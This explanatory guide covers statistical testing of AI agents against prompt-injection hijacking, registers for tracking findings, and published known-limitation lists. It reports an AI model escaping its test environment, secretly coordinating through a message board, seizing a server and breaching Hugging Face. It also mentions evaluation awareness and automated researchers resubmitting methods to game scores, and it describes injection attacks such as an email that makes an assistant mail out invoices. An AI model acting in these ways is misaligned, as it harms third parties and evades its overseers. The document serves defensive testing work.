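Bhardwaj uses such intervals to give a test three possible verdicts. The team sets a limit, and the agent passes if its whole interval is on the right side of the limit and fails if the whole interval is on the wrong side. Otherwise the test is inconclusive and the team needs more runs. In his example, an agent must do its task correctly at least 85% of the time. An agent with an observed rate of 90% gets an inconclusive verdict after 50 or 100 runs and passes after 200.

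If the invented team had decided in advance to tolerate a 2% success rate, the 9 in 150 would be a clear failure. The 0 in 60 would be inconclusive, and reporting it that way in a release note would be awkward but accurate.

### Separating "never" from "rarely"

Suppose the model's developer releases an update, and the original email now succeeds in 4 of 60 runs, up from 0 of 60 before. Fisher's exact test is the usual way to compare such small counts. If the update had changed nothing, the four successes would be equally likely to fall anywhere among the 120 runs, and the chance of all four falling in the later 60 would be 5.9%. A two-sided test adds the equally unlikely opposite result, giving a *p*-value of about 0.12, which is not significant at the conventional threshold of 0.05. Significance would have required at least six successes after the update.

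A manager could truthfully report that the test found no significant change while the assistant was still mailing out invoices. Fisher's test compares the two versions, which helps the team find out whether the update is to blame. But if the team had claimed that the flaw was gone, any one of the four successful attacks would be enough to disprove it, whatever the test found.

Teams avoid this confusion by deciding beforehand whether each test supports a claim of "never" or "rarely". "Never" suits rules that ordinary code enforces. If the recipient check wrongly lets one message through in a thousand runs, the code has a bug and the release should wait. For the model's own behaviour, where attacks are expected to succeed occasionally, the claim should be "rarely", and the team needs to fix a limit and a number of runs in advance. With a 2% limit, 4 successful attacks in 60 runs is a failure,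 because the whole Wilson interval (2.6% to 15.9%) is above the limit. The comparison with the earlier version did not reveal this problem.

If a team requires that attacks never succeed against the model, an occasional successful attack will block every release, and its engineers will probably switch the test off. Letting the recipient check fail rarely is worse, because an acceptable average failure rate can hide a flaw in the code.

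Checking that an attack's success rate has not risen past a set limit takes far more runs than people tend to expect. *SoK* (2026), an overview of attacks on agents, suggests a fixed number of attempts, such as 100 per attack route, and a release rule, such as no rise of more than 2 percentage points on any route. These two examples would work badly together. If an attack succeeded 6% of the time both before and after an update, and each version were tested 100 times, chance alone would produce a rise of more than 2 points in over a fifth of such comparisons.

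Bhardwaj gives a formula for the number of runs needed on each version. With a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 90% chance of catching a real change from rate *p*₁ to rate *p*₂, it is:

*n* = (1.645 + 1.282)² × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The team needs 164 runs of each version to detect a rise from 6% to 16%, and nearly 2,800 to detect a rise from 6% to 8%. The formula also applies to the harmless tasks. If the assistant used to complete 95% of them, detecting a drop to 85% takes 150 runs of each version, more than the "approximately 100" Bhardwaj himself quotes for a ten-point drop.

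A sequential test saves runs by checking the evidence after each one and stopping as soon as it is strong enough in either direction. In Bhardwaj's experiments this cut the average from 100 runs to 22, but every agent passed every run in that comparison, which is the easiest possible case. Bhardwaj also reports that comparing "fingerprints" of behaviour, such as the number of tokens and the structure of the steps, had 86% power, while pass-or-fail testing had none. Pass-or-fail testing had nothing to find because the pass rate never changed, so the 86% measures sensitivity to changes in how an agent works. Such a change might be a useful early warning, but someone would still have to find out whether it made the agent less safe.

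Larger test suites are more likely to raise a false alarm. If each of 50 independent tests has a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 92%. Statisticians correct for this by requiring stronger evidence from each test, and Bhardwaj includes such a correction. For a fixed number of runs, however, a stricter threshold also misses more real regressions. For security tests, it seems better to keep the more sensitive threshold and rerun any test it flags.

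### Why rewordings of one attack are not independent samples

The interval of 3.2% to 11.0% assumes that the 150 runs are independent. If they were 15 rewordings tried 10 times each, the 9 successes could have come from nine rewordings that worked once each, or from one that worked nine times out of ten. The average is 6% in both cases, but in the second, an attacker who finds that rewording will get an invoice from almost every message.

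The uncertainty differs too. When only one of the 15 rewordings works, the Wilson interval for the share of rewordings that work runs from about 1% to 30%. Another 15 rewordings might include none that work, or four. Running the same 15 another hundred times each would measure those 15 very precisely but provide no information about untried rewordings.

Rewordings of an attack also tend to fail together, because one person wrote them or because they rely on the same trick. Dziemian and colleagues found five families of near-identical attacks in their contest, and four of those families were each written entirely by one contestant. A hundred attacks from one family amount to far fewer than a hundred independent tests. A team learns more from a few attacks by several people, each built on a different idea, than from the same number of paraphrases.

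*Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026) handles a similar problem in a study of agents that fix software bugs. All the agents worked on the same bugs, so one easy bug could produce several successes. For its overall test, the study therefore added up the agents' results on each bug and used bugs, not individual attempts, as its units. The invented team could likewise count how many of its rewordings ever succeed and report that number beside the 9 in 150. It should also list each rewording's success rate.

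### What new and repeated attacks did in CAISI's evaluations

The model in CAISI's 2025 hijacking tests resisted older attacks much better than its predecessor had, but newly developed attacks raised the success rate from 11% to 81% in Workspace, one of AgentDojo's four simulated environments. A stored suite can therefore look reassuring long after it has stopped being a serious test. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, which simulate travel booking, Slack and banking, so someone who develops an attack on one agent may not need to know much about the next one.

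When CAISI repeated each attack 25 times, the success rate rose from 57% to 80%. It would have risen to almost 100% if every attempt had the same independent 57% chance of success. The cases probably differed, with some attacks working almost at once and others failing on all 25 attempts. Persistence helps an attacker most in the cases between those extremes and little elsewhere, but the overall average doesn't show which cases those are.

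For the same reason, CAISI recommends reporting each malicious task separately. Its five tasks included sending a harmless email to a stranger, running a malicious program, and a ransom attack in which the agent emails out the user's five largest files, deletes them and demands payment. File theft succeeded less often than average, but CAISI still considers it a risk worth defending against. An average gives the harmless email the same weight as the ransom demand, so it is a poor basis for deciding on a release.

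CAISI has since used hijacking tests to compare models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, states that agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, were on average 12 times as likely as agents on leading American models to follow malicious instructions. In the simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and sent out login details. The announcement is openly political, and in it a cabinet secretary praises a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI". The ratio also depends on which attacks the testers chose. Still, in a contest with different organisers and scenarios, Dziemian and colleagues also found open-weight models generally easier to hijack than the Claude and GPT families.

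However, a model's national origin is a poor guide to how well it resists hijacking. CAISI later found that GLM-5.2, another Chinese open-weight model, appeared potentially more robust against hijacking than the others it had evaluated. A deployer that switches models to save money could make its agent much easier or much harder to attack, and would have to rerun the tests to find out which.

### When to rerun the tests

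The most obvious reason to rerun the tests is a change of model. Microsoft's *Establish Recurring AI Red Teaming Validation Cadence* also lists new tools, changes to the data an agent draws on, and edits to the system prompt. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, notes that a provider's new model release or an updated set of documents can change a product's behaviour even if the host application stays the same. Model settings can also affect results. Dziemian and colleagues found that their stored attacks succeeded 35% of the time on Kimi K2 with extended reasoning off and 30% with it on.

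Replay tests cost almost nothing and statistical tests can be expensive, so it makes sense to run them on different occasions. The schedule for the invented assistant might look like this.

| Change | Tests to rerun |
|---|---|
| Any edit to the harness code | Replay tests and every "never" test |
| New model version, or a different reasoning setting | Everything, with newly written attacks |
| Edit to the system prompt | Stored email, hidden rewordings, harmless tasks |
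| New tool, or a changed tool description | The same, plus attacks that use the tool |
| Wider permissions | "Never" tests and attacks on whatever the assistant can now reach |
| No known change | Everything, at a fixed interval |

The last row covers unannounced changes. Microsoft suggests starting with quarterly tests for high-risk agents and tests every six months for the others, with extra tests after significant changes. Three months is a long gap between tests for an agent that reads strangers' mail every day. A small daily sample would be inexpensive to run and would reveal a large change sooner. With 20 runs a day, a jump in the attack's success rate from near zero to 30% would almost certainly show up on the first day, but a rise to 1% would produce only about one success every five days.

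### How a test suite loses its value

If a test suite never changes, it gradually stops measuring security, often because its attacks become public. A developer may train on a published attack deliberately, or it may enter the next model's training data by accident. The model then handles that text well but may do no better against a new attack. Dziemian and colleagues released their test environments but held back most of the attack texts, publishing only a set of attacks on Qwen that had failed against every closed model. They offer to run the full set for others on request and plan new contests every quarter. However, outsiders can't check the unpublished attacks for mistakes. CAISI's staff had to fix several bugs in AgentDojo's standard scenarios, which they could do because those scenarios were public.

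Old attacks also favour new models because testers developed them against earlier ones. The stored attacks from the contest succeeded 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Some of that drop is probably real progress, but contestants had developed many of the attacks against the older model and none against the newer one, which Dziemian and colleagues tested only afterwards. A fair comparison would give testers equal time to attack each version.

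Engineers can overfit to a test suite even if they never see its contents. Suppose they try 30 versions of the system prompt and keep the one with the lowest score on the hidden rewordings. Part of that score is luck, because the chosen prompt happens to suit those particular rewordings. The testers therefore need another set that they use only once, on the version the team intends to release. They can also limit how often engineers may ask for a score. Chen and colleagues had the same problem with their automated researchers, some of which resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a better result.

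A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual, a problem known as evaluation awareness. It could recognise the invented mailbox as a test because the mailbox has only a dozen messages, no family news and an "outside" address that appears in every run. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, has urged NIST to support methods for dealing with evaluation awareness. It is unclear how much the problem distorts hijacking tests. If it does, the hijacking success rate measured in the test mailbox would be too low, and extra runs would not correct it.

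Testers can make the mailbox more realistic by filling it with several years of plausible mail and changing the names and addresses between runs. They can also compare the assistant's behaviour in tests with logs from real use, if the users have agreed. Tests of the recipient check don't have this problem, because the check is ordinary code and handles a test address like any other.

Microsoft advises teams to keep running the original attacks alongside newly developed ones. Rerunning the old email can still reveal a careless change that undoes the fix, such as an engineer restoring an earlier system prompt. The new attacks show whether the assistant has become harder to hijack. The team should report the two results separately, because a growing number of old attacks that no longer work would lower the combined attack success rate every month, even if the assistant had not improved.

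## How findings are tracked until they are closed

In the invented invoice example, the retest showed only a partial fix, because the original email no longer worked but nine reworded versions did. The engineer who wrote revision 19 of the system prompt has probably moved on to other work. To make sure someone returns to the finding, the team needs a register, which is a list with one entry per finding. Each entry stays open until someone closes it with evidence.

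*AGENTSEC07-BP05 Regular security assessments and red teaming*, guidance from Amazon Web Services, lists failing to track findings as a common mistake in testing agents. It says that the problems then persist, and the review creates work without improving security.

### What the register holds

Each entry links to the full record of the finding and adds an owner, a deadline, a status, and links to the fix and the retest. The owner should be a person. *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security* (Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov, 2026) recommends that the person accountable for an agent should come from the team that can revoke its access, not the team that chose the product. An owner from that team can stop the agent when a fix is late, instead of only sending reminders.

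The deadline depends on the severity grade. The invented team allows 7 days for a Critical finding, 30 for High and 90 for Medium. Putting the deadlines in writing before the first finding arrives matters more than the exact numbers, because engineers can usually find a good reason to delay a particular fix. The entry for the invoice finding might look like this.

| Field | Entry (invented) |
|---|---|
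| Finding | Assistant mails an invoice to an outsider on a stranger's instruction; full record of 11 May |
| Owner | Head of mail services, who can switch off outgoing mail for the assistant |
| Severity and deadline | High; due 10 June |
| Status | Mitigated since 22 May |
| Fix | System prompt, revision 19 |
| Retest | Original message 0 of 60; reworded messages 9 of 150 |
| Checked by | Tester B, who did not write the fix |
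| Next step | Recipient check in the harness |
| Related entries | Reports to the model developer and the harness maker |

AWS recommends keeping these records in versioned storage so that earlier copies survive each edit. Without versioning, anyone about to miss a deadline can change the date without leaving a trace.

The related entries are easy to neglect, but they matter because two findings that look harmless apart can be serious together. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI at first thought the product's other protections made the flaws impossible to exploit. It then combined them with a hijacking attack, and the resulting chain worked about half the time. A sophisticated attacker could have used it to control the computer systems the agent could reach in that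 session and to impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. A team that had closed the two flaws as "not exploitable" would have had no reason to revisit them when somebody found a new way to hijack the agent.

### Four statuses and the evidence for each

A register needs few statuses, but each must require evidence. Otherwise "resolved" soon comes to mean that an engineer has changed something.

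| Status | What it means | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| Open | The flaw exists and nothing has reduced it | The record of the finding |
| Mitigated | The flaw is rarer or less harmful but still there | Retest counts for the original attack and for variants, and a statement of what still works |
| Resolved | A condition that the attack needs is gone | A description of that condition, tests showing its absence, and a clean retest with new variants |
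| Accepted | Someone with authority has decided to live with the remaining risk | A named approver, a reason, an expiry date, and the latest retest counts |

The invoice finding is mitigated rather than open because the fix did some good. The 0 in 60 result is not enough to mark it resolved, since it leaves out the nine reworded messages. The deadline still applies, because somebody has to finish the work or accept the remaining risk. If mitigation were enough to meet a deadline, teams could meet every deadline with the easiest change to the system prompt.

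Suppose the harness maker adds the recipient check, and every attempt to mail an unlisted address fails. The owner can then mark the finding resolved, because the policy it cites forbids only mail to addresses the user has not chosen. But the model still follows strangers' instructions that don't involve sending mail. That behaviour breaks a different policy, so it needs its own entry, which will probably stay marked "mitigated" for as long as the product exists. If both problems shared one entry, the team would have to either mark it resolved while the model still follows strangers' instructions, or leave it open even though the mail problem is fixed.

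Accepting a weakness is appropriate when nobody knows how to remove it or when removing it would ruin the product. The approver should be accountable for any resulting loss. An engineer about to miss a deadline has too much to gain from accepting the risk, and usually wouldn't have to explain a leaked invoice to a customer. The reason has to be specific enough for a later reader to test. "Low likelihood" is too vague, but a reader can tell when "only the 40 staff in the pilot use the assistant, and they handle no client invoices" is no longer true.

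The expiry date on an acceptance forces somebody to notice the finding that day. For an agent, it makes sense to end the acceptance early if the model, tools or permissions change, because the retest counts behind it no longer describe the system in use.

Companies also accept risks without meaning to. When a vendor calls a behaviour expected and declines to change it, a company that keeps using the product accepts the risk. Neelou and colleagues recommend that the company record the behaviour as an accepted risk in its own register. The entry then names someone at the company who knows about the problem, information the vendor's reply lacks.

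### What standards and laws add

Software companies had procedures for tracking flaws long before they had agents. ISO/IEC 30111, an international standard on handling vulnerabilities, sets out how a vendor receives a report, verifies it, develops a remedy, releases it and follows up. Most of this applies to agents unchanged. Verification is harder, because a single failed attempt to reproduce an attack on an agent shows very little. A team that follows the standard should also require a minimum number of runs before anyone may reject a report as impossible to reproduce.

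The US government's plan of action and milestones is closer to the register itself. In it, an agency lists the known weaknesses of a system, the planned corrections and the dates for each stage. The milestones suit flaws that take several steps to remove. The invoice finding would have one date for the system prompt and another for the recipient check, so a reader could see that work remained after the first step.

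Unlike either of these, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires ordinary companies to report flaws in limited circumstances. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers of "products with digital elements" have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents through a single website run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the deadlines. After becoming aware of the event, a manufacturer has 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. A final report is due 14 days after a fix or mitigation exists for an exploited vulnerability, or one month after the fuller notification for a severe incident.

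Suppose a manufacturer establishes at 9 a.m. on 1 October that criminals are using a flaw in its agent. It has to send the warning by 9 a.m. on 2 October and the notification by 9 a.m. on 4 October. If it releases a fix on 20 October, the final report is due by 3 November. The first two deadlines run from when the manufacturer becomes aware that the flaw is being used, which can be later than the first suspicious log entry. According to Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report*, the European Commission's guidance allows a prompt initial assessment and treats the manufacturer as aware once it is reasonably certain.

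The duty doesn't cover most findings from a red-team review, because a flaw that nobody has exploited maliciously doesn't have to be reported, even if no patch exists. Voluntary reports of vulnerabilities and near misses would suit these findings better, but the website doesn't accept them yet.

Whether the act applies also depends on how the software is delivered. Mondaq's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act's Vulnerability And Incident Reporting Requirements* explains that the act covers software supplied to users to run on their own machines, along with any remote processing that the manufacturer is responsible for and that the product needs to perform one of its functions. Software that people reach only through a browser is not covered on its own. A coding agent that developers install therefore seems to be covered, along with its maker's own servers. If the maker rents the model from another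 company, it is less clear whether that company's servers are covered, because the maker may not be responsible for them. The invented assistant runs on a webmail page and would be outside the act, though the same assistant sold as a phone app would probably be covered.

| Practice | What it supplies | Which agents it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 30111 | Steps from a report to a released remedy | Any, if the vendor chooses to follow it |
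| Plan of action and milestones | A dated list of uncorrected weaknesses | Those inside US government systems |
| Cyber Resilience Act reporting | Deadlines for telling the authorities | Mainly installed agents sold in the EU, once someone exploits a flaw or a severe incident occurs |

None of the act's reporting deadlines require a manufacturer to finish a repair. The final report is due only once a measure exists, and that measure can be a mitigation rather than a full fix. A manufacturer could add a sentence to the system prompt and file its final report on time while reworded versions of the attack still work. More demanding duties begin on 11 December 2027, including handling vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for the product's expected lifespan if that is shorter. For now, a deployer that wants to know whether a flaw is gone has to ask the manufacturer.

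### How vendors handled the August 2025 disclosures

Johann Rehberger, an independent security researcher, put many vendors to that test at once. In August 2025 he published a report every day on prompt-injection flaws in AI tools, most of them coding agents. Willison (2025), in *The Summer of Johann*, summarised the first 15, which covered ten products. Eight of those reports concerned three coding agents, Devin, OpenHands and Google's Jules.

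Rehberger had told the vendors first, and each report describes how the disclosure went. Some vendors fixed the flaws, but in what Willison calls an alarming number of cases, the vendor had not done so within the 90 or 120 days Rehberger allowed. Willison doesn't count the outcomes. His list marks one flaw as fixed, in the coding agent Amp, and gives CVE numbers for two others, in Cursor and GitHub Copilot, but a CVE number doesn't show that a flaw was fixed. For the remaining 12, the list doesn't distinguish vendors who refused to make a change from vendors who never replied.

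When a vendor refuses to fix a flaw, customers can at least record the refusal in a register, but when the vendor doesn't respond, they can't tell whether a fix is a week away or nobody has read the report.

Willison says the flaws were left unfixed because closing most of them would have made the tools much less useful. A coding agent works poorly if it can't run commands or reach the internet. If he is right, many of these vendors had in effect accepted a risk to their customers. Without a published approver, reason or expiry date, those customers couldn't tell whether a vendor had weighed the risk or neglected the flaw.

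The same kind of mistake was still turning up a year later. Two of the 2025 reports, on ChatGPT and Codex, described lists of approved internet addresses that included places where anyone could set up a server. A third described commands that Claude Code ran without asking and that could send data out. Meged's last finding about Claude Code, which became public in June 2026, again used an approved website where anyone could create pages. Anthropic's developers could have learned of the problem from the reports about OpenAI's products. A register that records the cause of each flaw, and includes flaws published about competitors, would give a team a reason to check its own list of approved addresses.

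### How many claimed defences anyone can check

In the AI Risk Quadrant (AIRQ), published in June 2026, Neelou and colleagues scored 100 agents in ten classes to measure how far vendors' claims of protection rest on evidence. Only 17% of the credit they gave for defences had public evidence behind it, such as published research, code that outsiders can inspect, or documented compliance.

The percentages are shares of points, not of agents or of individual defences. Under the scoring in Adversa AI's *AIRQ Introduction*, an agent earns up to three points for each of five kinds of defence: filtering inputs, isolating the agent, controlling its actions, filtering outputs and monitoring. Publicly verifiable evidence can earn all three points, and technical documentation from the vendor can earn two. A defence that a rater can only infer from the product's design earns at most one.

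The assessment scored the 100 agents using public documents, not by attacking them. Software built on AI models collected the documents, turned them into profiles and computed the scores. Another automated review checked the scores against the cited evidence, then people looked at whatever it had flagged and approved the final set. The scores describe default settings, so a strong sandbox that customers must switch on adds nothing to the score.

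Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* describes the 83% as defences that lack independent verification, but Neelou explains in the same article that verification here means evidence from public sources. The 83% therefore measures disclosure. A company with excellent isolation and a confidential report from outside testers would look much like one that only advertises good defences. The other 17% have not necessarily been tested and found to work, because open code counts as public evidence even if no outsider has attacked it.

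The selection of agents probably makes the market look better defended than it is, because AIRQ left out agents with too little public evidence to score, and their defences would be the hardest to check. Adversa AI also warns that two raters may give the same agent different scores. The main report lists isolation among the least verifiable defences, which is hard to reconcile with the description of the method, where Adversa AI expresses high confidence in isolation scores because outsiders can verify a product's architecture.

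Adversa AI's *AIRQ* (2026), which calls itself the first independent security rating for agents, found almost no correlation between a vendor's compliance certificates and its agent's defences, except in monitoring. Adversa AI is an AI security company and led the work, although people from other organisations contributed to it and reviewed it. The finding is still useful to a buyer, because the public usually has only a vendor's statement that a control exists, and a certificate doesn't supply the missing evidence.

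*External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* (The Straits Times, October 2026) reported that OpenAI said it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but that the outside reviewers had not verified the fixes. A register should therefore record who confirmed each fix, and treat a vendor's own confirmation as weaker evidence than a retest by someone else.

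### What OpenAI's staff noticed before the Hugging Face breach

A finding can also fail to reach the register. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published on 26 August, shows that staff had seen related behaviour weeks earlier. Agents that were supposed to work separately had been leaving one another notes on an internal server meant for software packages.

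| Date | What staff noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and some forbidden internet access | Agents went on using the board into July |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to an evaluation whose agents were using the board and probing the network | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | After the server failed, responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it | OpenAI took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it |
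| 7 July | | Hacking evaluations resumed |

The leaders who handled the July failure didn't know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant, even though on-call responders had identified the board eight days earlier. They treated the failure as a compromised server. OpenAI closed the known routes and, on 6 July, reported the underlying vulnerability to JFrog, the company that makes the server software. Three early attempts to reach the internet through the rebuilt server failed. On 8 July, agents got through by another route and set up a new message board. The breach of Hugging Face followed between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI did not link the breach to its agents until 20 July.

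The July repair was a mitigation that people treated as a resolution. It blocked the reported route, but a variant worked within two days. If there had been entries from May and June that named the cause, whoever approved the restart would have had to ask why so many separate agents used the same trick.

The message board also shows why a register should cover more than vulnerabilities. Agents first built it with credentials that OpenAI had given them, without exploiting a vulnerability. A security team that logs only broken controls might reasonably have left it out, and a team studying the models' behaviour might have considered it the security team's responsibility.

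The most important gap in the evidence is the lack of an independent account of what OpenAI staff saw in May and June and what they did about it. OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that it asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July. For the earlier months there is only the company's own account, which Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises as a failure to act on several warning signs. The technical report puts it more mildly, saying that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the company is still reviewing how its procedures shaped the response.

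On 27 June an alert went off, and the people who investigated it correctly identified what the agents were doing. Their mistakes were in what they decided to do next and whom they told. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That may be true, but more alerts would not necessarily have prevented either mistake.

Another change addresses this more directly. OpenAI now expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The 27 June alert was genuine, so under this rule staff should have paused the run. OpenAI is also writing down which behaviours require escalation, which teams must take part, and who may stop or restart a run. In August, it was still developing the severity levels. The pause rule will be disruptive if false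 alarms are common, and managers under pressure to finish a test will be tempted to interpret "conclusively" loosely.

### Measures of tracking, and how people game them

A manager with 200 findings can't read every entry each week and will want a few summary numbers. The most popular is time to fix, measured from the first report to a confirmed fix. Teams often calculate it only from closed findings. Suppose a team has ten findings, closes six easy ones in five days each, and leaves four hard ones open for 200 days. Its average time to fix stays at five days until it closes a hard one. If it does so on day 200, the average jumps to nearly 33 days, so the team looks worse for fixing a hard flaw. Reporting the age of the open findings beside the average shows how long the hard ones have been waiting.

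People can also make the number look better by counting from a later date, such as when an engineer accepts the ticket rather than when the tester reports the flaw. Lowering a finding's severity grade extends its deadline without making the repair any faster, so a sudden run of findings downgraded just before they fall due is worth checking.

The reopen rate is the share of findings marked resolved that turn out not to be. It measures the quality of repairs only if somebody keeps testing, because a team that never retests has a reopen rate of zero. A team can also keep the rate low by logging each successful variant as a new finding. Meged's three rounds against Claude Code's GitHub Action would then count as three fixed findings with none reopened, although grouped by cause they could be a single weakness that came back twice. People should therefore not decide whether a variant belongs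 to an old entry if their own reopen rate depends on the answer.

A very low rate of reopened findings can mean that testers ran few retests or didn't try hard. The rate can also rise without the agent getting weaker, because testers with a better automated attacker will reopen more old findings. Reports should show the number of retests and how hard the testers tried next to the rate.

The age of accepted risks shows whether temporary decisions have become permanent. The usual way to hide that age is to record each renewal as a new entry, so that a risk the company has tolerated for three years appears to be two months old. The register should count from the first acceptance and show the number of renewals. Some approvers will also defeat the purpose of an expiry date by setting it ten years away, so the team needs a maximum term.

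Accepting findings can also distort the other two measures. A team under pressure to shorten its time to fix can accept the findings it can't repair quickly, which removes them from open work without changing the agent. In the invented case, the owner could accept the nine successful rewordings on 9 June, a day before the deadline, and report that no High finding was overdue.

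## What a known-limitation list contains and how it qualifies a safety claim

Suppose the owner of the invented invoice finding accepts the remaining risk on 9 June. The register then records the risk accurately, but only the company's staff can read it. Customers keep connecting the assistant to mailboxes that contain contracts, without knowing that it sometimes emails documents to strangers. The developer publishes a known-limitation list to tell them.

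### The parts of an entry

Customers read an entry to find out whether a flaw affects them and what they can do about it. They need advice, which the internal record lacks, but they don't need the logs or the suspected cause. The entry for the invoice flaw might look like this.

| Part | Entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| Affected versions | Model M 4.1 with mail harness 2.3, system prompt revisions 18 and 19 |
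| Conditions | The assistant can read mail from outsiders and send mail without the user's approval |
| What can happen | A stranger's message can make the assistant send a document from the mailbox to an outside address. Its reply to the user may not mention this |
| How often, in which test | Revision 18: 12 of 40 runs. Revision 19: 0 of 60 runs with the same message, 9 of 150 with reworded ones. Our own testers wrote the messages and sent one per run |
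| What the user can do | Switch on approval for outgoing mail and check each recipient, or let the assistant read only selected messages |
| Status | Mitigated on 22 May by revision 19. We accept the remaining risk until 9 September while we build a recipient check |
| Date | Published 10 June; next review by 9 September |

The conditions are probably the most useful part, because customers control some of them. A company that requires approval for outgoing mail can see that it is much less exposed than one that doesn't.

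The entry should describe the test beside the counts, because a reader who saw only "6%" might take it for the chance of losing an invoice. That chance also depends on how many malicious messages arrive and how good they are. If the entry hasn't changed by the review date of 10 September, customers know that the developer has missed its own deadline. The entry leaves out the wording of the malicious message, since customers can protect themselves without it.

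By contrast, an entry such as "The assistant may be vulnerable to prompt injection" is vague. It is true of every agent that reads strangers' text, including agents nobody has tested, so the developer could have written it before the review began. It gives customers nothing to act on, whether they grant the agent open permissions or approve every message. No test result could disprove it, and no fix would require the developer to delete it.

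### Known flaws, untested areas and limits of the tests

The invoice entry describes a known flaw. The list should also name untested areas. For the invented assistant, these are attachments, calendar invitations and series of messages that build on one another. The developer can't give a success rate for any of these. A customer who depends on one of them should test it or wait until the developer has.

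The list should also include the limits of the tests, as well as flaws in the assistant, because these limits are reasons to suspect that the true rates are higher than the published ones. The model may have recognised the small test mailbox as a test, one small team wrote all the rewordings, and 60 clean runs are compatible with an attack success rate of nearly 5%.

Developers often have an incentive to blend all this into one paragraph of caveats, which leaves readers unable to tell an area that passed its tests from one that nobody tested. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of public information about 30 agents, avoids a similar ambiguity by using three labels. "None found" means the compilers found no information, "None" means they confirmed that a feature was absent, and "Not applicable" means the question made no sense for that agent. A developer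 reporting its own tests could likewise separate "no attempts" from "no successes in 300 attempts".

### How a limitation changes a safety claim

A safety claim holds for a stated use under stated conditions. Suppose the invented developer claims on its website that the assistant "is safe to use with client mail". Once the developer knows about the nine successful rewordings, it has to address that claim.

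The developer can narrow the use the claim covers, for example to mailboxes that receive mail only from colleagues, or add a condition, such as approval for all outgoing mail. It may have to withdraw the claim if the limitation is evidence that the claim is false. If the developer had claimed that the assistant "ignores instructions in incoming mail", the nine successes would contradict that claim, and no setting in the mail harness would make it true.

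Developers will usually prefer to add a condition, since customers can then keep using the product. But each condition makes the product less useful to some customers, such as the sales representative who would have to approve messages all day. If few customers can meet the conditions, the claim may be true but not apply to the way most of them use the product.

Sometimes a developer adds an entry to the list without changing the safety claim. That can be right if the claim already excluded the affected use. Otherwise, either the claim is now false or it was too vague for any finding to contradict.

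### Safety cases and defeaters

Safety engineers set out claims of this kind in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe for a specific use in a specific setting. The claim is at the top, with the reasons for it underneath and the evidence for each reason below that. Before the testers tried any rewordings, the invented developer could have argued as follows:

1. Claim: the assistant doesn't mail documents to people its user has not chosen.
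2. Reason: since revision 19, the model ignores instructions in strangers' messages.
3. Evidence: the attack that used to work succeeded in 0 of 60 runs.

A defeater is a reason the argument might fail. The philosopher John Pollock distinguished rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to think a conclusion is false, from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt that the evidence supports the conclusion. For example, someone who sees a wall that looks red, and then learns that a red lamp is shining on it, no longer has a good reason to call it red, though it may still be red.

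The nine successful rewordings are rebutting defeaters, since in each of those runs the model followed a stranger's instructions and an invoice went out. The small test mailbox is an undercutting defeater because it makes the 60 clean runs weaker evidence that the assistant is secure, without showing that it is insecure. The untested attachments also undercut the argument, because the evidence covers only message bodies, while the claim covers everything the assistant reads.

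This difference affects what the developer has to do next. More testing, in a realistic mailbox or with attachments, might answer an undercutting defeater. The nine invoices won't go away with more testing, so the developer has to change either the product or the claim. The rewritten claim might read:

"With Model M 4.1, mail harness 2.3 and approval switched on for outgoing mail, the assistant sends only messages that its user has approved. It sometimes follows instructions in strangers' messages, so users should check the recipient and contents of each outgoing message before approving it."

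The argument for this claim rests on the approval step in the harness, so it no longer matters that the model sometimes obeys a stranger. The untested routes also matter less, because the harness asks for approval whether an email, an attachment or the user prompted the message. The developer now needs different evidence, showing that every way of sending something out passes through the approval step. The new claim would be false if the assistant could attach a file to a calendar invitation without asking for approval.

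Users who approve outgoing messages without reading them are a harder problem. Suppose a user does this one time in ten and each malicious message has a 6% chance of persuading the model. An invoice then leaks after 0.6% of malicious messages. If those chances are independent and an attacker sends 100 messages, the probability that at least one invoice leaks is about 45%. The rewritten claim would still be true, because the user did approve the outgoing message. A customer who wants to know that invoices won't leak needs a stronger claim, which the developer can't honestly make until it has built the recipient check.

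### Lists of unfixed faults in other industries

The lists that chip makers publish come closest to what a customer of an agent needs. In July, Intel (2026) issued the third revision of its list of errata, or design errors, for the Core Series 3 processors. For each of the 37 errors, Intel gives the problem, its implication, any workaround, and a status. Intel marks 36 of them "No Fix", which means it has no plans to correct them.

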